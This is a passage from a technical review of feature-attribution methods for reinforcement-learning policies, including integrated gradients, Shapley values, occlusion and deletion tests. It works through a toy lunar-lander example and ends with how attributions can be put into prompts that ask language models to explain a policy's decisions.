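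The state that an all-zero reference represents also depends on where each feature's origin is. If the designers had measured height from a platform 2 units above the ground, and adjusted the network to match, the all-zero reference would be the hovering craft in the table's second row. Moving a feature's zero point changes IG's attributions, but changing its units does not. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tests IG on input changes that do not affect the prediction, and finds that whether the attributions stay consistent depends on the reference and the kind of change.

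Another common reference is the average of many recorded states, which suits explanations of what is unusual about the current moment. However, the average may not be a possible state. Leg contact is recorded as 0 or 1, for example, but its average may be 0.1. Averaging can also cancel out leans to the left and right. *Best of both worlds* (2021), on image networks, also considers medians, random noise and a reference chosen to make the network's output as uncertain as possible. For a lander, a maximally uncertain reference would be a state in which the policy gives its actions nearly equal probabilities, which is perhaps the best meaning of "neutral" for a decision. However, there may be many such states, and they may give different attributions.

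One can also average the attributions over many references. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several related methods and Expected Gradients, which samples references from a distribution, typically the data themselves. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one reference, but it can hide disagreement between references. Averaging the table's first two rows gives +2.25 for speed and −0.25 for height. The two height values are −1 and +0.5, which partly cancel, so a reader who saw only the average would conclude that height hardly mattered.

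A corrupted reference is the actual input with part of it damaged, such as a blurred camera image. The attributions then show what the damaged information contributed when it was intact. Features that keep their actual values in the reference get exactly zero, as height does in the table's third row. Nguyen uses this to hold the earlier words of an answer fixed while attributing the next word to the prompt. This changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens about as much as using a different score did, with a correlation of 0.63.

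### Paths through unfamiliar states

Training corrected the network's output only in states that the agent visited. Even when both endpoints are realistic, blends between them can be impossible, such as the one with a leg half touching the ground. The network may respond oddly to these blends, and those responses enter the average.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) show in *Jacobian Scopes* how this can go wrong in a language model. They asked which words led a small LLaMA model to describe someone as "liberal". The plain gradient at the actual input pointed to "Columbia", but IG with an all-zero reference obscured that word and gave disproportionate weight to the earliest words. Close to the reference, at α around 0.01, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the first positions. The researchers attribute this to attention sinks, such models' tendency to attend to the first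 tokens regardless of content. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often ranked highest. The final attribution came mostly from inputs that did not resemble any sentence.

This diagnosis rests on one worked example. Liu and colleagues also tested six models on two datasets, zeroing out the tokens that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the correct word's log-probability fell. IG had the best average in only one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The effect of the path shows more clearly when IG is compared with the gradient at the actual input multiplied by the input, which needs no path. On the first dataset, where lower scores are better, IG scored −0.69 on Gemma-3 1B and the simpler method scored −1.56. When the tokens were replaced with padding instead of zeros, the two methods were level on that model (−0.81 and −0.80). On LLaMA-3.2 3B, IG was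 behind either way. The path therefore seems to make IG worse in some models, but how much worse depends partly on the test, which itself feeds the network unnatural inputs.

A small lander policy has no attention sinks, but it may have other peculiarities between the states it was trained on. The same diagnosis works there, which is to compute the gradients at each blend and check whether a few unusual ones dominate the sum.

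A path can also cross points where the network switches between subnetworks. Nguyen used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the path, and gradients don't capture these jumps. The completeness gap was 56 percent with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. Holding the choice of subnetworks fixed reduced the gap to 17 percent with 200 steps. Despite the gap, the attributions identified influential tokens better than random rankings did for 91 percent of the outputs in a deletion test. A large gap makes the individual numbers less trustworthy, but the order of the features may still be informative.

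### One step or a whole episode

Attributions cover a single step, so they leave out an action's later effects and the policy's earlier choices. The attributions for firing a side engine at step 60 can't include the touchdown at step 200 that the firing makes possible. Similarly, the lander may be falling fast at step 140 because the policy didn't brake at step 120. "It braked because it was falling fast" is then correct for step 140 but omits that the policy's earlier choice caused the fast fall.

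Saulières treats feature importance and expected outcomes as two separate ways to explain an action. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) combines them. Its agent predicts features of the future for each action and computes the Q-values from those predictions. Integrated gradients (IG) then divides the difference between two actions' Q-values among the predicted features, following a path from one action's predictions to the other's. For a lander, the explanation could be that firing the engine scored higher because it made a crash less likely. The other action serves as the reference, so there is no need to pick an arbitrary one. However, the method requires an agent with this structure, so it cannot explain an ordinary policy after training.

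The score can also cover the whole episode. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses the expected reward over everything a language model generates and divides it among the model's internal components. The attributions sum to the difference in expected reward between the normal model and the reference. Shapley values can divide an agent's return in a similar way. Attributions of this kind account for delayed consequences but no longer explain any single action.

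For policies with a memory, the result also depends on how far back the attributions go. A recurrent network carries a list of internal numbers from step to step. If IG holds those numbers fixed, earlier inputs get no credit. If IG treats them as features, some credit goes to numbers without names, which an LLM cannot put into words. Tracing the computation back to the original inputs gives readable features, but there can be many of them. The cloud controller that received 15 time steps of seven features had 105 inputs to explain.

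Stacked frames, where the policy receives the last few observations together, can hide a quantity that the policy relies on, such as speed. Suppose the small lander has no speed sensor and gets its previous and current heights instead, 2.5 and 1. The difference gives its speed, 1.5, so the same rule becomes 2 × (previous − current) − current. From a reference of (0, 0), IG gives +5 to the previous height and −3 to the current one. Adding these gives +2 for height, and an LLM would write that the craft fired because of its height, even though this is the same policy that fired because of its speed.

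Some policies also receive their own last action as an input, so an explanation of the lander's behavior could be "It is firing because it was already firing." Nguyen describes the equivalent problem in language models, whose earlier output becomes input for the next token. In his test, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the total attribution and the question 25 percent. He calls it a fallacy to conclude from such figures that the prompt mattered little, since the prompt also shaped those earlier tokens.

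Averaging attributions over an episode mixes decisions that may have little in common. If height has an attribution of +0.5 in half of the steps and −0.5 in the other half, its signed average is zero. If the score at each step is for the chosen action, the average also combines reasons for firing with reasons for doing nothing. It is safer to average separately for each action and each phase of the landing. The reference state should stay the same throughout the episode, because using a running average as the reference can change the attributions even when the policy's behaviour stays the same.

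### Four robots that follow directions

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, had to make all of these choices for four much larger navigation policies. Each policy receives a written instruction, such as "go down the hall", along with current and past camera images, and generates tokens that encode the next movements. For the IG score, they kept the generated tokens fixed and averaged their log-probabilities. The reference was a corrupted version of the input's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text or image inside the model.

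Makowski and colleagues compared integrated gradients (IG) with an intervention method, which corrupts parts of the input and measures how far the robot's planned path moves. For 200 decisions, they marked the image regions that a person would consider important. Among the top 1 percent of pixels, the intervention method hit the marked regions more often than IG for all four policies. For the policy CorrectNav, the rates were 66 and 52 percent. Among the top 50 percent, IG was level or slightly ahead for three of the four policies. Makowski and colleagues describe the IG maps as more diffuse and suspect that gradients shrink over the long path back through the model.

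This comparison doesn't establish which method is more faithful. The marked regions show what a person would look at, so if the policy relies on something else, a faithful map should miss them. The two methods also explain different scores, log-probability in one case and movement in the other.

Their memory experiments give more evidence about the time span. They blurred the stored images, oldest first, and measured the effect on single decisions and on whole journeys. Blurring affected the decisions of a policy called AwareVLN less than those of the other policies. Yet with 90 percent of the images blurred, AwareVLN's success rate fell from 58 to 16 percent, while that of CorrectNav, whose decisions were quite sensitive to blurring, fell only from 56 to 36 percent. Small changes in single decisions can evidently add up over a journey, and a policy can recover from large ones. These results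 come from interventions, but attributions for single steps also fail to show how much an input matters over a whole journey.

### What an explanation has to disclose

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with five settings: the score, what stays fixed, the output being explained, the process that generates it, and the features that can receive credit. The reference state is missing from his list, although in the lander it decides the sign. For a policy, a usable list would be:

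- the action score, with its unit and any alternative action it involves
- the values of the reference state, the reason for choosing it, and its score
- the features, memory or internal choices that stayed fixed
- the time step, or the steps and the method of averaging
- the completeness gap and any rescaling of the attributions

The effect of rescaling attributions is easy to overlook. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Explainability*, the online Lunar Lander demonstration, puts its attributions through a softmax so that they read like probabilities. For the small lander's attributions of +3 and −1, and a third feature with no effect (0), the shares would be about 94, 2 and 5 percent. The softmax removes the signs and ranks the irrelevant feature above the one that counted against firing.

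With the settings included, the lander's explanation would read: "At this moment, the policy scored firing 2 points higher than doing nothing. It scores the two equally when the lander hovers at height 2. Compared with that state, the lander's falling speed accounts for 1.5 points of the difference and its lower height for 0.5." This is clumsier than "it braked because it was falling fast near the ground", but a reader can check it.

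## Do other attribution methods agree, and do attributions show what a policy uses?

Attributions depend on the method even when the action score, reference state and time step are fixed. In the earlier example, the small lander falls at speed 1.5 from height 1, with a score of max(0, 2s − h) = 2, and the reference is a craft at rest on the ground. IG gives +3 for speed and −1 for height. Occlusion, a simpler method, resets one feature at a time to its reference value and records how far the score drops. With speed reset, the score is max(0, 0 − 1) = 0, a drop of 2. With height reset, the score rises to 3, a drop of −1. Occlusion therefore gives +2 for speed and −1 for height, which sum to 1, although the score is 2 points above the reference.

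The missing point comes from an interaction between the features. Height lowers the score by one point when the craft is falling fast but has no effect when it is standing still, because the score cannot go below zero. Occlusion measures height's effect only at full speed.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a team, deal with such interactions by averaging. Start from the reference, add the features one after another, and record how much each one changes the score when it arrives. Then do the same for every possible order. The lander has only two orders:

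| Order | Speed adds | Height adds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, then height | 3 | −1 |
| Height, then speed | 2 | 0 |
| Average | +2.5 | −0.5 |

For n features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out feature i, where |C| is the number of features in C and v(C) is the score when only those features are present. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in C come before i. The second is the change in score when i is added to C.

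Shapley proved that only this division meets four conditions, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* restates for policies: the shares sum to the total; the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of the shares in each; players that always contribute equally get equal shares; and a player that never contributes gets nothing. In the paper's example, a parliament of 100 members has two parties of 49 and one of 2. Any two parties have a majority and no party has one on its own, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

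The uniqueness proof doesn't make IG wrong. It covers games in which a player is either in or out, whereas IG also uses the states in between, such as half the speed at half the height. The three methods answer different questions:

| Method | Speed | Height | Sum | What the number for speed measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +2 | −1 | 1 | The drop in score if the craft stopped falling at this height |
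| Shapley values | +2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | The average gain from adding the speed, before or after the height |
| IG | +3 | −1 | 2 | The gain from speed as both features grow together from the reference |

Only the occlusion value supports the sentence "if the craft had not been falling, it would have had no preference for firing". An LLM given one of these numbers under the label "importance of speed" cannot determine which sentence the number supports.

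All three methods give +3 and −1 for a linear policy, such as 2s − h without the max. Disagreement between them is therefore a simple warning that no single number describes a feature's role. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all three may use the same unsuitable reference.

### What happens when a feature is missing?

Many Shapley methods average the policy's output over values that a missing feature could have had, instead of setting the feature to its reference value. Two versions are common. The marginal version draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, while the conditional version draws them only from states that match the known values.

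Suppose a policy's score is the falling speed, and the craft spends half its time at speed 2 and height 2 and the other half at rest on the ground. In the fast state, the marginal version gives speed +1 and height 0. The conditional version gives each +0.5, because a height of 2 implies a speed of 2. It therefore gives credit to height, which the policy doesn't use. The marginal version avoids this, but it requires running the policy on a craft at height 2 with no speed, which never occurs. An engineer looking for a bad sensor connection probably wants the marginal version. The conditional version suits questions about which information the behaviour depends on, and the Shapley framework for reinforcement learning mainly uses it.

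That framework, called SVERL, defines the probability of an action with partial knowledge as an average over the states the agent visits:

v(C) = E[ π(a|S) | S matches the current state on the features in C ]

The paper considers other definitions, such as training a new policy on the reduced input or feeding the network a special value for "unknown". A new policy would solve a different problem and might behave differently from the original. A network that never received the special value in training would not necessarily treat it as missing information. Among all policies that use only the features in C, the average above deviates least from the original in squared error.

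The choice can change an explanation even if the behaviour is the same. In the paper's example, a car turns right at a junction where a sign shows the direction and distance of its destination. Agent A would follow the direction if it saw only that, and would choose at random if it saw only the distance. Agent B would turn right on either piece of information alone. Both are certain to turn right when they see the whole sign, but direction gets +0.5 and distance 0 for Agent A, while each gets +0.25 for Agent B. The explanations differ only because the agents would act differently if they saw just part of the sign, which is not the situation being explained.

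The average is hard to compute from recorded data when features are continuous. A landing log rarely contains two states with exactly the same height, let alone the same height, angle and speed. Computing the average therefore requires interpolating between similar states, and any errors in the interpolation carry over into the attributions.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

SVERL also separates behaviour, outcomes and predictions, which earlier work often mixed up. Behaviour is the probability of an action. Outcomes are the consequences of acting, here the expected return. Predictions are estimates of that return, such as the output of a value network.

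At the junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The direction on the sign affects which way the car turns but not how far it travels. The distance on the sign may not affect the car at all, but it helps an observer predict how long the drive will take. Whether the sign mattered can therefore depend on whether we mean the car's behaviour, the distance travelled or the observer's prediction.

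To explain an outcome, SVERL hides features from the policy in a single state, lets it act on the averaged probabilities there, and restores full information afterwards. It then compares the expected returns. For a lander in mid-air, one step without a speed reading would probably reduce the return very little, because the policy can correct its mistake at the next step. Speed could then have a large attribution for the action and a tiny one for the return. The same paper says that previous Shapley-based work on reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes, although some of it appeared to.

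### The cost of exact values

Eight features form 256 subsets, so exact Shapley values for the full Lunar Lander take 256 evaluations of v, which is easy when missing features take their reference values. The cloud controller's 105 inputs form about 4 × 10³¹ subsets, too many to evaluate. SHAP, a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the values instead. Its kernel version evaluates a limited number of subsets and fits the attributions to them by weighted least squares. An older approach samples random feature orders and averages each feature's contributions. DeepSHAP, the method in *TalkToAgent*, uses the network's structure to reduce the number of evaluations.

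Averaging over visited states multiplies the computation required. Beechey and Şimşek (2025) point out in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* that the computation for an exact explanation is on the order of 2ⁿ times the number of states, where n is the number of features. Explaining outcomes requires a separate return estimate for every combination of a state and a feature subset. Sampling would have to start again for each new state and after each change to the policy.

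Beechey and Şimşek's method, FastSVERL, trains networks to estimate Shapley values. One network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the action probabilities that the policy produces when it sees every feature. Many states look the same once masked, so the network's best prediction is the average of the action probabilities across those states, which is exactly v(C). Another network learns to output the Shapley values directly from a state and an action. For explaining outcomes, a single value network takes the explained state and the feature subset as extra inputs, which replaces millions of separate estimates. The method is designed to follow a policy that is still learning and to use data that other policies collected.

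The paper proves that both networks give exact values for every state the policy visits if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the best possible solution. Real training doesn't reach that solution. The paper also describes an extension that halved the computation and improved accuracy in preliminary experiments.

One detail matters for anyone who checks attributions by their sum. The second network's outputs need not add up to the right total, so FastSVERL spreads the gap equally over the n features:

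φᵢ = φ̂ᵢ + (1/n) × (required total − Σⱼ φ̂ⱼ)

After this step the sum is always correct, so it can't show whether the individual attributions are accurate. If such a network estimated +1 and +1 for the small lander, whose Shapley values are +2.5 and −0.5, the correction would leave the wrong estimates unchanged because both pairs sum to 2. With IG, a completeness gap does reveal some numerical errors.

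### Blurred screens and SARFA

Researchers used images to explain game-playing agents long before anyone put attributions into prompts. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. The resulting saliency map highlights the regions where blurring had a large effect. A region can be highlighted even if it affects only actions that the agent would not have taken.

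*Explain Your Move* introduced a method called SARFA to address this. SARFA alters each feature and records the drop Δp in the chosen action's probability. It also computes a number K, which is close to 1 if the other actions keep their relative probabilities and close to 0 if those change a lot. The feature's importance is the harmonic mean, 2KΔp/(K + Δp). With Δp = 0.4, a feature scores 0.55 if K = 0.9 but only 0.16 if K = 0.1. The second feature scores lower because altering it also changes the relative probabilities of the other actions, so its effect is less specific to the chosen one. SARFA scores are not shares of a total, so an LLM explaining them should not write that a feature "accounts for" some part of a decision.

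### Deleting and inserting features

These methods disagree, and there is no list of correct attributions to compare them with. Most tests therefore change the input and measure how the policy responds. A deletion test removes features from highest to lowest attribution and plots the probability of the chosen action after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking produces a large area.

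On the small lander, using scores instead of probabilities, deleting speed lowers the score from 2 to 0, and then deleting height leaves it at 0. Deleting height first raises the score to 3, which supports ranking speed first. Occlusion, Shapley values and IG all rank speed first, so they get identical results. These tests check only the order of the features, but an LLM receives the attribution values and may write that speed mattered "three times as much" as height.

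*Why the Agent Made that Decision* ran both tests on six environments in 2025. It compared the blurring method, SARFA and several methods from image recognition with its own VisionMask, a network that learns to produce saliency maps. One of the others, RISE, covers the image with many random masks and assesses their effects. The following areas are percentages:

| Game | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
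|---|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros* | SARFA | 55.6 | 21.4 |
| | RISE | 18.9 | 38.0 |
| | VisionMask | 20.4 | 67.6 |
| *Seaquest* | SARFA | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| | RISE | 8.1 | 29.0 |
| | VisionMask | 6.4 | 34.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | SARFA | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| | RISE | 26.2 | 45.7 |
| | VisionMask | 17.0 | 62.8 |

SARFA does better than RISE on the deletion test in *Seaquest* and *Ms. Pac-Man* but much worse on the insertion test, possibly because removing one crucial object is enough to disrupt a decision, while restoring the decision takes that object and everything else the network relies on. The tests hardly separate the methods in the driving simulation, where all six score between 19.8 and 20.9 on deletion.

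A third test keeps only the highlighted parts of the screen and checks whether the policy still chooses the same action. In *Super Mario Bros*, the policy did so 96 percent of the time with VisionMask and 17 percent with the blurring method. The test favors VisionMask because it resembles VisionMask's training objective, which rewards masks that preserve the chosen action. The blurring method's maps were not designed to be used as masks.

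Each of these tests has to replace what it removes with something else. When VisionMask used black pixels instead of the game's background, its deletion area improved from 20.4 to 16.8, but its insertion area worsened from 67.5 to 51.7. Blurring gave the worst deletion area, 25.0. These differences are as large as many of those between methods.

The replacement raises a more serious difficulty. A policy may change its action because it lost information it was using, or because the altered input is unlike its training inputs. For example, removing height from a real lander state can leave a craft at pad level with a steep angle, high speed and no leg contact. A deletion test can then give an attribution method a high score for finding the features whose removal disrupts the network most. IG's path can also pass through unfamiliar states, so IG and a deletion test can share the same error and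 appear to confirm each other. Retraining on the reduced input, as Yu and colleagues did with their walking robot, avoids unfamiliar inputs but evaluates a new policy.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds this objection into its definition of faithfulness. It calls an attribution faithful only if the attribution predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance (agreement) and training prepared the model for those interventions (validity). For the small lander and the intervention "set speed to its reference", IG predicts a drop of 3, but the actual drop is 2. IG therefore meets the agreement condition only with a tolerance of at least 1, while Shapley values need at least 0.5. Occlusion agrees exactly because it measures the effect of this intervention, but it can still fail the validity condition.

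One remedy is to hide parts of the input at random during training, so that the model learns to handle missing inputs. Researchers have built a language model this way, and a policy could be trained similarly, with a flag for each hidden feature. Deletion tests on that policy would then make sense. But the hiding has to be done during training, so it doesn't help with a policy that is already in use.

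### Scrambling the network

Another kind of check alters the policy rather than the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. A map that describes what the network learned should change drastically. Some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before, which means that those maps mostly showed edges in the image. The researchers also trained networks on randomly assigned labels and compared their maps with those of properly trained networks. Plain gradient maps changed under both kinds of randomization. Methods that multiply a gradient by the input are harder to judge by eye, because the input itself makes the object's outline visible in the map.

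IG also has this last weakness when applied to a lander's numerical features. Scrambling the weights changes the slopes but not the features' distances from the reference, so a feature far from its reference tends to keep a large attribution whatever the weights are. The absolute attributions of a trained policy and a random one could therefore look fairly similar. The signs should be less stable, which is another reason to keep them.

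The check is quick and worth running on any pipeline, but passing it is only weak evidence that an attribution is correct, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still misstate which features the policy uses.

### Rebuilding the action from its attributions

If attributions contain the reasons for an action, they should be enough to predict it. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test attributions for DQN agents in three Atari games. For each feature of the state, such as a piece of food in *Pac-Man*, they computed attributions for every available action and noted the action for which the feature scored highest. Each feature within a certain distance of the agent counted as a vote for its highest-scoring action, and the prediction was the action with the most votes. Agreement is the proportion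 of states in which the prediction matched the agent's actual choice.

| Game | Highest agreement | Best attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man*, objects on a grid | 0.66 | Occlusion |
| *Pac-Man*, screen images | 0.37 | Occlusion |
| *Breakout* | 0.46 | Occlusion |
| *Space Invaders* | 0.34 | Plain gradient |

The results come from 7,419 frames for the grid version and 6,000 for each of the others. Picking one of *Pac-Man*'s four directions at random would agree a quarter of the time. IG was never the best method. Chen and colleagues suspect that its path runs through states that don't exist in the game. They also used a reference of all zeros, which they concede has no meaning there. Agreement was always better with probabilities than with raw outputs.

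It is unclear from the low numbers how much of the error comes from the attributions, because the vote ignores the size of each attribution and counts a feature that barely favours "west" as much as one that strongly favours it. The distance limit also adds the researchers' knowledge of each game. They tried many limits and reported the best results, so the numbers are, if anything, too high.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested the influence of features more directly. Across 6,000 states of *Pac-Man*, they altered all features at a given distance from the agent and checked whether its action changed. Distant features had very little influence, yet some attribution maps gave distant food very high scores. Both results can be right, because food can raise the score of an action the agent would have chosen anyway. But a reader told that the agent "went west because of the food in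 the far corner" will expect it to act differently when that food is gone.

Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, start from a similar complaint, that local Shapley values don't enable people to predict or reproduce an agent's behaviour. They recorded 100 runs each of DQN, PPO and A2C agents (A2C is another common training algorithm) on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. They grouped the states by their Shapley values, looked for states on the border between groups, and fitted a straight boundary through them. For the DQN agent, the boundary is

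−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018 = 0

where x and ẋ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent pushes one way on one side of the boundary and the other way on the other. These simple rules performed about as well as the networks they came from.

It is unclear how much the attributions contributed to this result. Shapley values sum to the policy's output minus its average output, so their total already shows which action the agent took. Fitting a boundary to the recorded states and actions without attributions might have worked equally well. CartPole is also a very easy problem, and a formula of this kind is unlikely to describe a policy with a hundred inputs.

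### Changing the game itself

The most informative tests change the situation and run the policy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) first surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent, making 46 claims in all. All 46 rested on the assumption that the agent was focusing on the highlighted area, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence. Some could not have been tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

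Atrey and colleagues' best-known case is *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel at one side of the brick wall, so that the ball gets behind the wall and clears the upper rows. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, and people had taken this to mean that the agent learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the maps should also highlight a tunnel somewhere else. Using a version of the game that lets an experimenter set the position of every object, Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, mirrored them, and mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, and found that the saliency pattern did not follow the tunnel.

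They distinguish this kind of intervention from the ones that produce saliency maps. Blurring a patch of the screen changes pixels without changing the game's state, and may create an image the game could never display. Moving the bricks inside the game produces a valid screen with the same concepts in a new arrangement. However, moving the agent to test one thing may also alter several others that matter.

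The *Breakout* result refutes people's interpretation of the map, but the map itself may have been accurate. The network could have learned about a tunnel in only one place, perhaps because its play always opened one there, and a faithful map would then not highlight tunnels elsewhere. People generalized from one state to a rule, as an LLM does when it writes that a lander "brakes when it falls fast".

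Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims: certain concepts are salient, *therefore* the agent has learned a certain representation, *which results in* a certain behaviour. For the lander, the claim might be that leg contact is salient, therefore the policy has learned to detect touchdown, which results in it switching off the engines. One can then test this by placing the same craft in the simulator with and without leg contact, at several angles and speeds, and checking whether contact makes the policy switch off the engines.

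*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows that experiments sometimes confirm claims based on attributions. It summed the saliency of all pixels in each object, averaged the results over a fixed set of 50 frames, and tracked the averages during training. In *Breakout*, agents trained with DQN and a variant called QR-DQN ended with about 60 percent of their saliency on the bricks. For A2C and PPO agents the figure was about 20 percent, even though QR-DQN, A2C and PPO reached similar game scores. These profiles suggested that the DQN-type agents would perform worse if the bricks looked different. When the researchers changed the bricks' colour, the DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward and the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none, across ten agents per algorithm. Recolouring the wall and the score display, which none of the agents relied on according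 to the profiles, had no measurable effect.

A version of *Pong* with two balls gave a similar result. Some agents earned rewards only for the usual ball, and others earned them for both. Each agent was given 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents that earned nothing for the second ball still had some saliency on it and sometimes chased it, which nobody would have learned from their scores.

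The main saliency method here was layer-wise relevance propagation, which lacks implementation invariance, one of the axioms Sundararajan and colleagues require. The central findings also held with plain gradients, smoothed gradients and blurring. This agreement supports the result but somewhat weakens the case for the axioms, since a method can violate one and still highlight the right objects.

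This is the best evidence among these studies that attributions track what policies use, but it comes from averages over many frames and comparisons between groups of agents. It does not establish that the attributions for a single decision, such as the one at step 140, are correct, and a prompt uses attributions for single decisions. The brick test also in effect compares two families of algorithms, which differ in more than their saliency.

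### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of attribution methods cannot replace the direct tests, at least for many of the questions people care about.

Suppose two policies decide whether to fire the engine from falling speed alone, and both give firing a score of 0 at rest and 2 at speed 1.5. In policy P, the score rises at a constant rate. In policy Q, it rises to 3 at speed 1 and then falls by 2 for each further unit of speed. Any complete method must attribute +2 to speed in both policies, because speed is the only feature. But a slightly faster fall would strengthen P's preference for firing and weaken Q's. At speed 1.6, P's score is about 2.13 and Q's is 1.8. Anyone who predicts this change from the attribution alone must give the same answer for both policies,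 and will be wrong about one of them. Including more features doesn't solve the problem, since with IG or Shapley values, adding a separate function of height to both scores leaves speed's attribution at +2.

The theorem generalizes this to any attribution method that is complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of their attributions. IG and SHAP both qualify. The theorem also assumes a class of models rich enough that behavior near the state can vary while the attributions stay the same, a condition neural networks easily meet. It applies to questions about how the model behaves near the state, such as whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether the model responds to the feature there at all. Under these assumptions, no rule for answering such questions from the attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.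 If a rule returns yes in 80 percent of the cases where the true answer is yes, then in the worst case it also returns yes in at least 80 percent of the cases where the true answer is no, which is no better than answering yes at random 80 percent of the time.

This worst-case theorem proves that such a pair of policies exists, but not that training is likely to produce one. Most trained landers may well behave more like P than like Q, and the *Breakout* experiments suggest that attributions are often informative in practice. The result also doesn't apply to questions that an attribution answers by definition, such as how IG divides the difference from the reference, or to a policy known to be linear, because its slope is the same everywhere. The plain gradient, which is not complete, does answer the question about a very slightly faster fall, but not about a much faster one.

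Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model. For the question about speed 1.6, this takes a single evaluation, while IG takes dozens of gradients and does not answer it.

Someone who accepts all of this can still use attributions to decide what to test. Atrey and colleagues have this use in mind when they call saliency maps exploratory, and the recoloured bricks are an example of it working. Attributions help only modestly with eight features, because an engineer can vary each one in turn within minutes. With 105 inputs, or with objects on a screen that can move, change colour or disappear, nobody can try every combination, so a ranking that is right more often than not saves a lot of work.

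When attributions are used this way, a false alarm wastes one experiment, but an omission is worse. In the state from the earlier example where height alone keeps the engine off, IG gives height an attribution of exactly zero, so an engineer working down the list would never test it.

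## How are attributions turned into a prompt for a language model?

The simplest prompt for explaining a decision is a list of feature names and numbers with a request to explain them. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to have LLMs write short narratives from SHAP values. *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes pairing each feature with its SHAP value and asking a model such as GPT-4 to explain how important the features were. Both papers explain predictions, such as credit scores, rather than policies.

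For the small lander, the recipe gives "descent speed, +3" and "height, −1". This output omits which action the policy took, how fast the craft was falling and what the numbers are relative to. An LLM can still write a fluent explanation by filling the gaps from prior knowledge. The following prompt leaves fewer gaps. It assumes that speed is in metres per second and height is in metres.

> Explain one decision of a learned landing policy to an engineer in no more than two sentences. The policy fired the engine, and the only alternative was to do nothing. The state has only two features: descent speed, which is 1.5 metres per second (positive means falling), and height above the ground, which is 1 metre. The action score is the preference for firing over doing nothing, and zero means no preference. The score is 2 in the current state and 0 in the reference state, which is a craft at rest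 on the ground (descent speed 0, height 0). Integrated Gradients attributes +3 points of the score to descent speed and −1 to height, which add up to the difference of 2. A positive number means that the feature raised the score compared with the reference state. Keep every sign and name the reference state. Do not state goals, plans or reasons from training. Do not say what the policy does in other states or what would happen if a feature changed. If the numbers give no reason for the decision, say so.

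### Names, units and current values

A policy's code usually identifies its inputs by number, so whoever builds the prompt has to add the names. If they swap two names, the LLM writes a fluent explanation of the wrong features. Sign conventions cause subtler errors. In Lunar Lander, vertical velocity is negative when the craft falls, so an LLM that receives "vertical velocity −0.8, attribution +1.8" may write that a low speed favoured firing the engine. Adding the note "negative means falling" to the prompt prevents this.

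Names also bring in the LLM's prior knowledge. Portelli's master's thesis, *Enhancing Transparency and Interpretability in AI-Driven Algorithmic Trading* (2026), studies agents that trade the thirty Dow Jones stocks. It replaces each stock's symbol with an alias such as "Asset_01" and blanks out the dates, which makes it harder for the LLM to draw on what it remembers about the market. One could do the same for the lander by calling its features "feature A" and "feature B", then using a script to restore the real names in the finished text.

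Many policies receive scaled inputs. In Portelli's agents, every continuous input is scaled to between −1 and 1, and a reader learns very little from a price of −0.2. The prompt should therefore give values in their original units. IG attributions don't need converting, because they are measured in points of the action score and don't change with the units of the inputs.

An LLM can't tell from a feature's value alone whether that value is large. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) had this problem with a system that turns SHAP values into narratives. The hand-written examples for one test set, on malware in PDF files, used phrases such as "the large metadata size", and narratives in that style scored zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that the scoring LLM rejected the comparisons because it had no information about typical file sizes. They recommend adding such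 information where people want comparative words.

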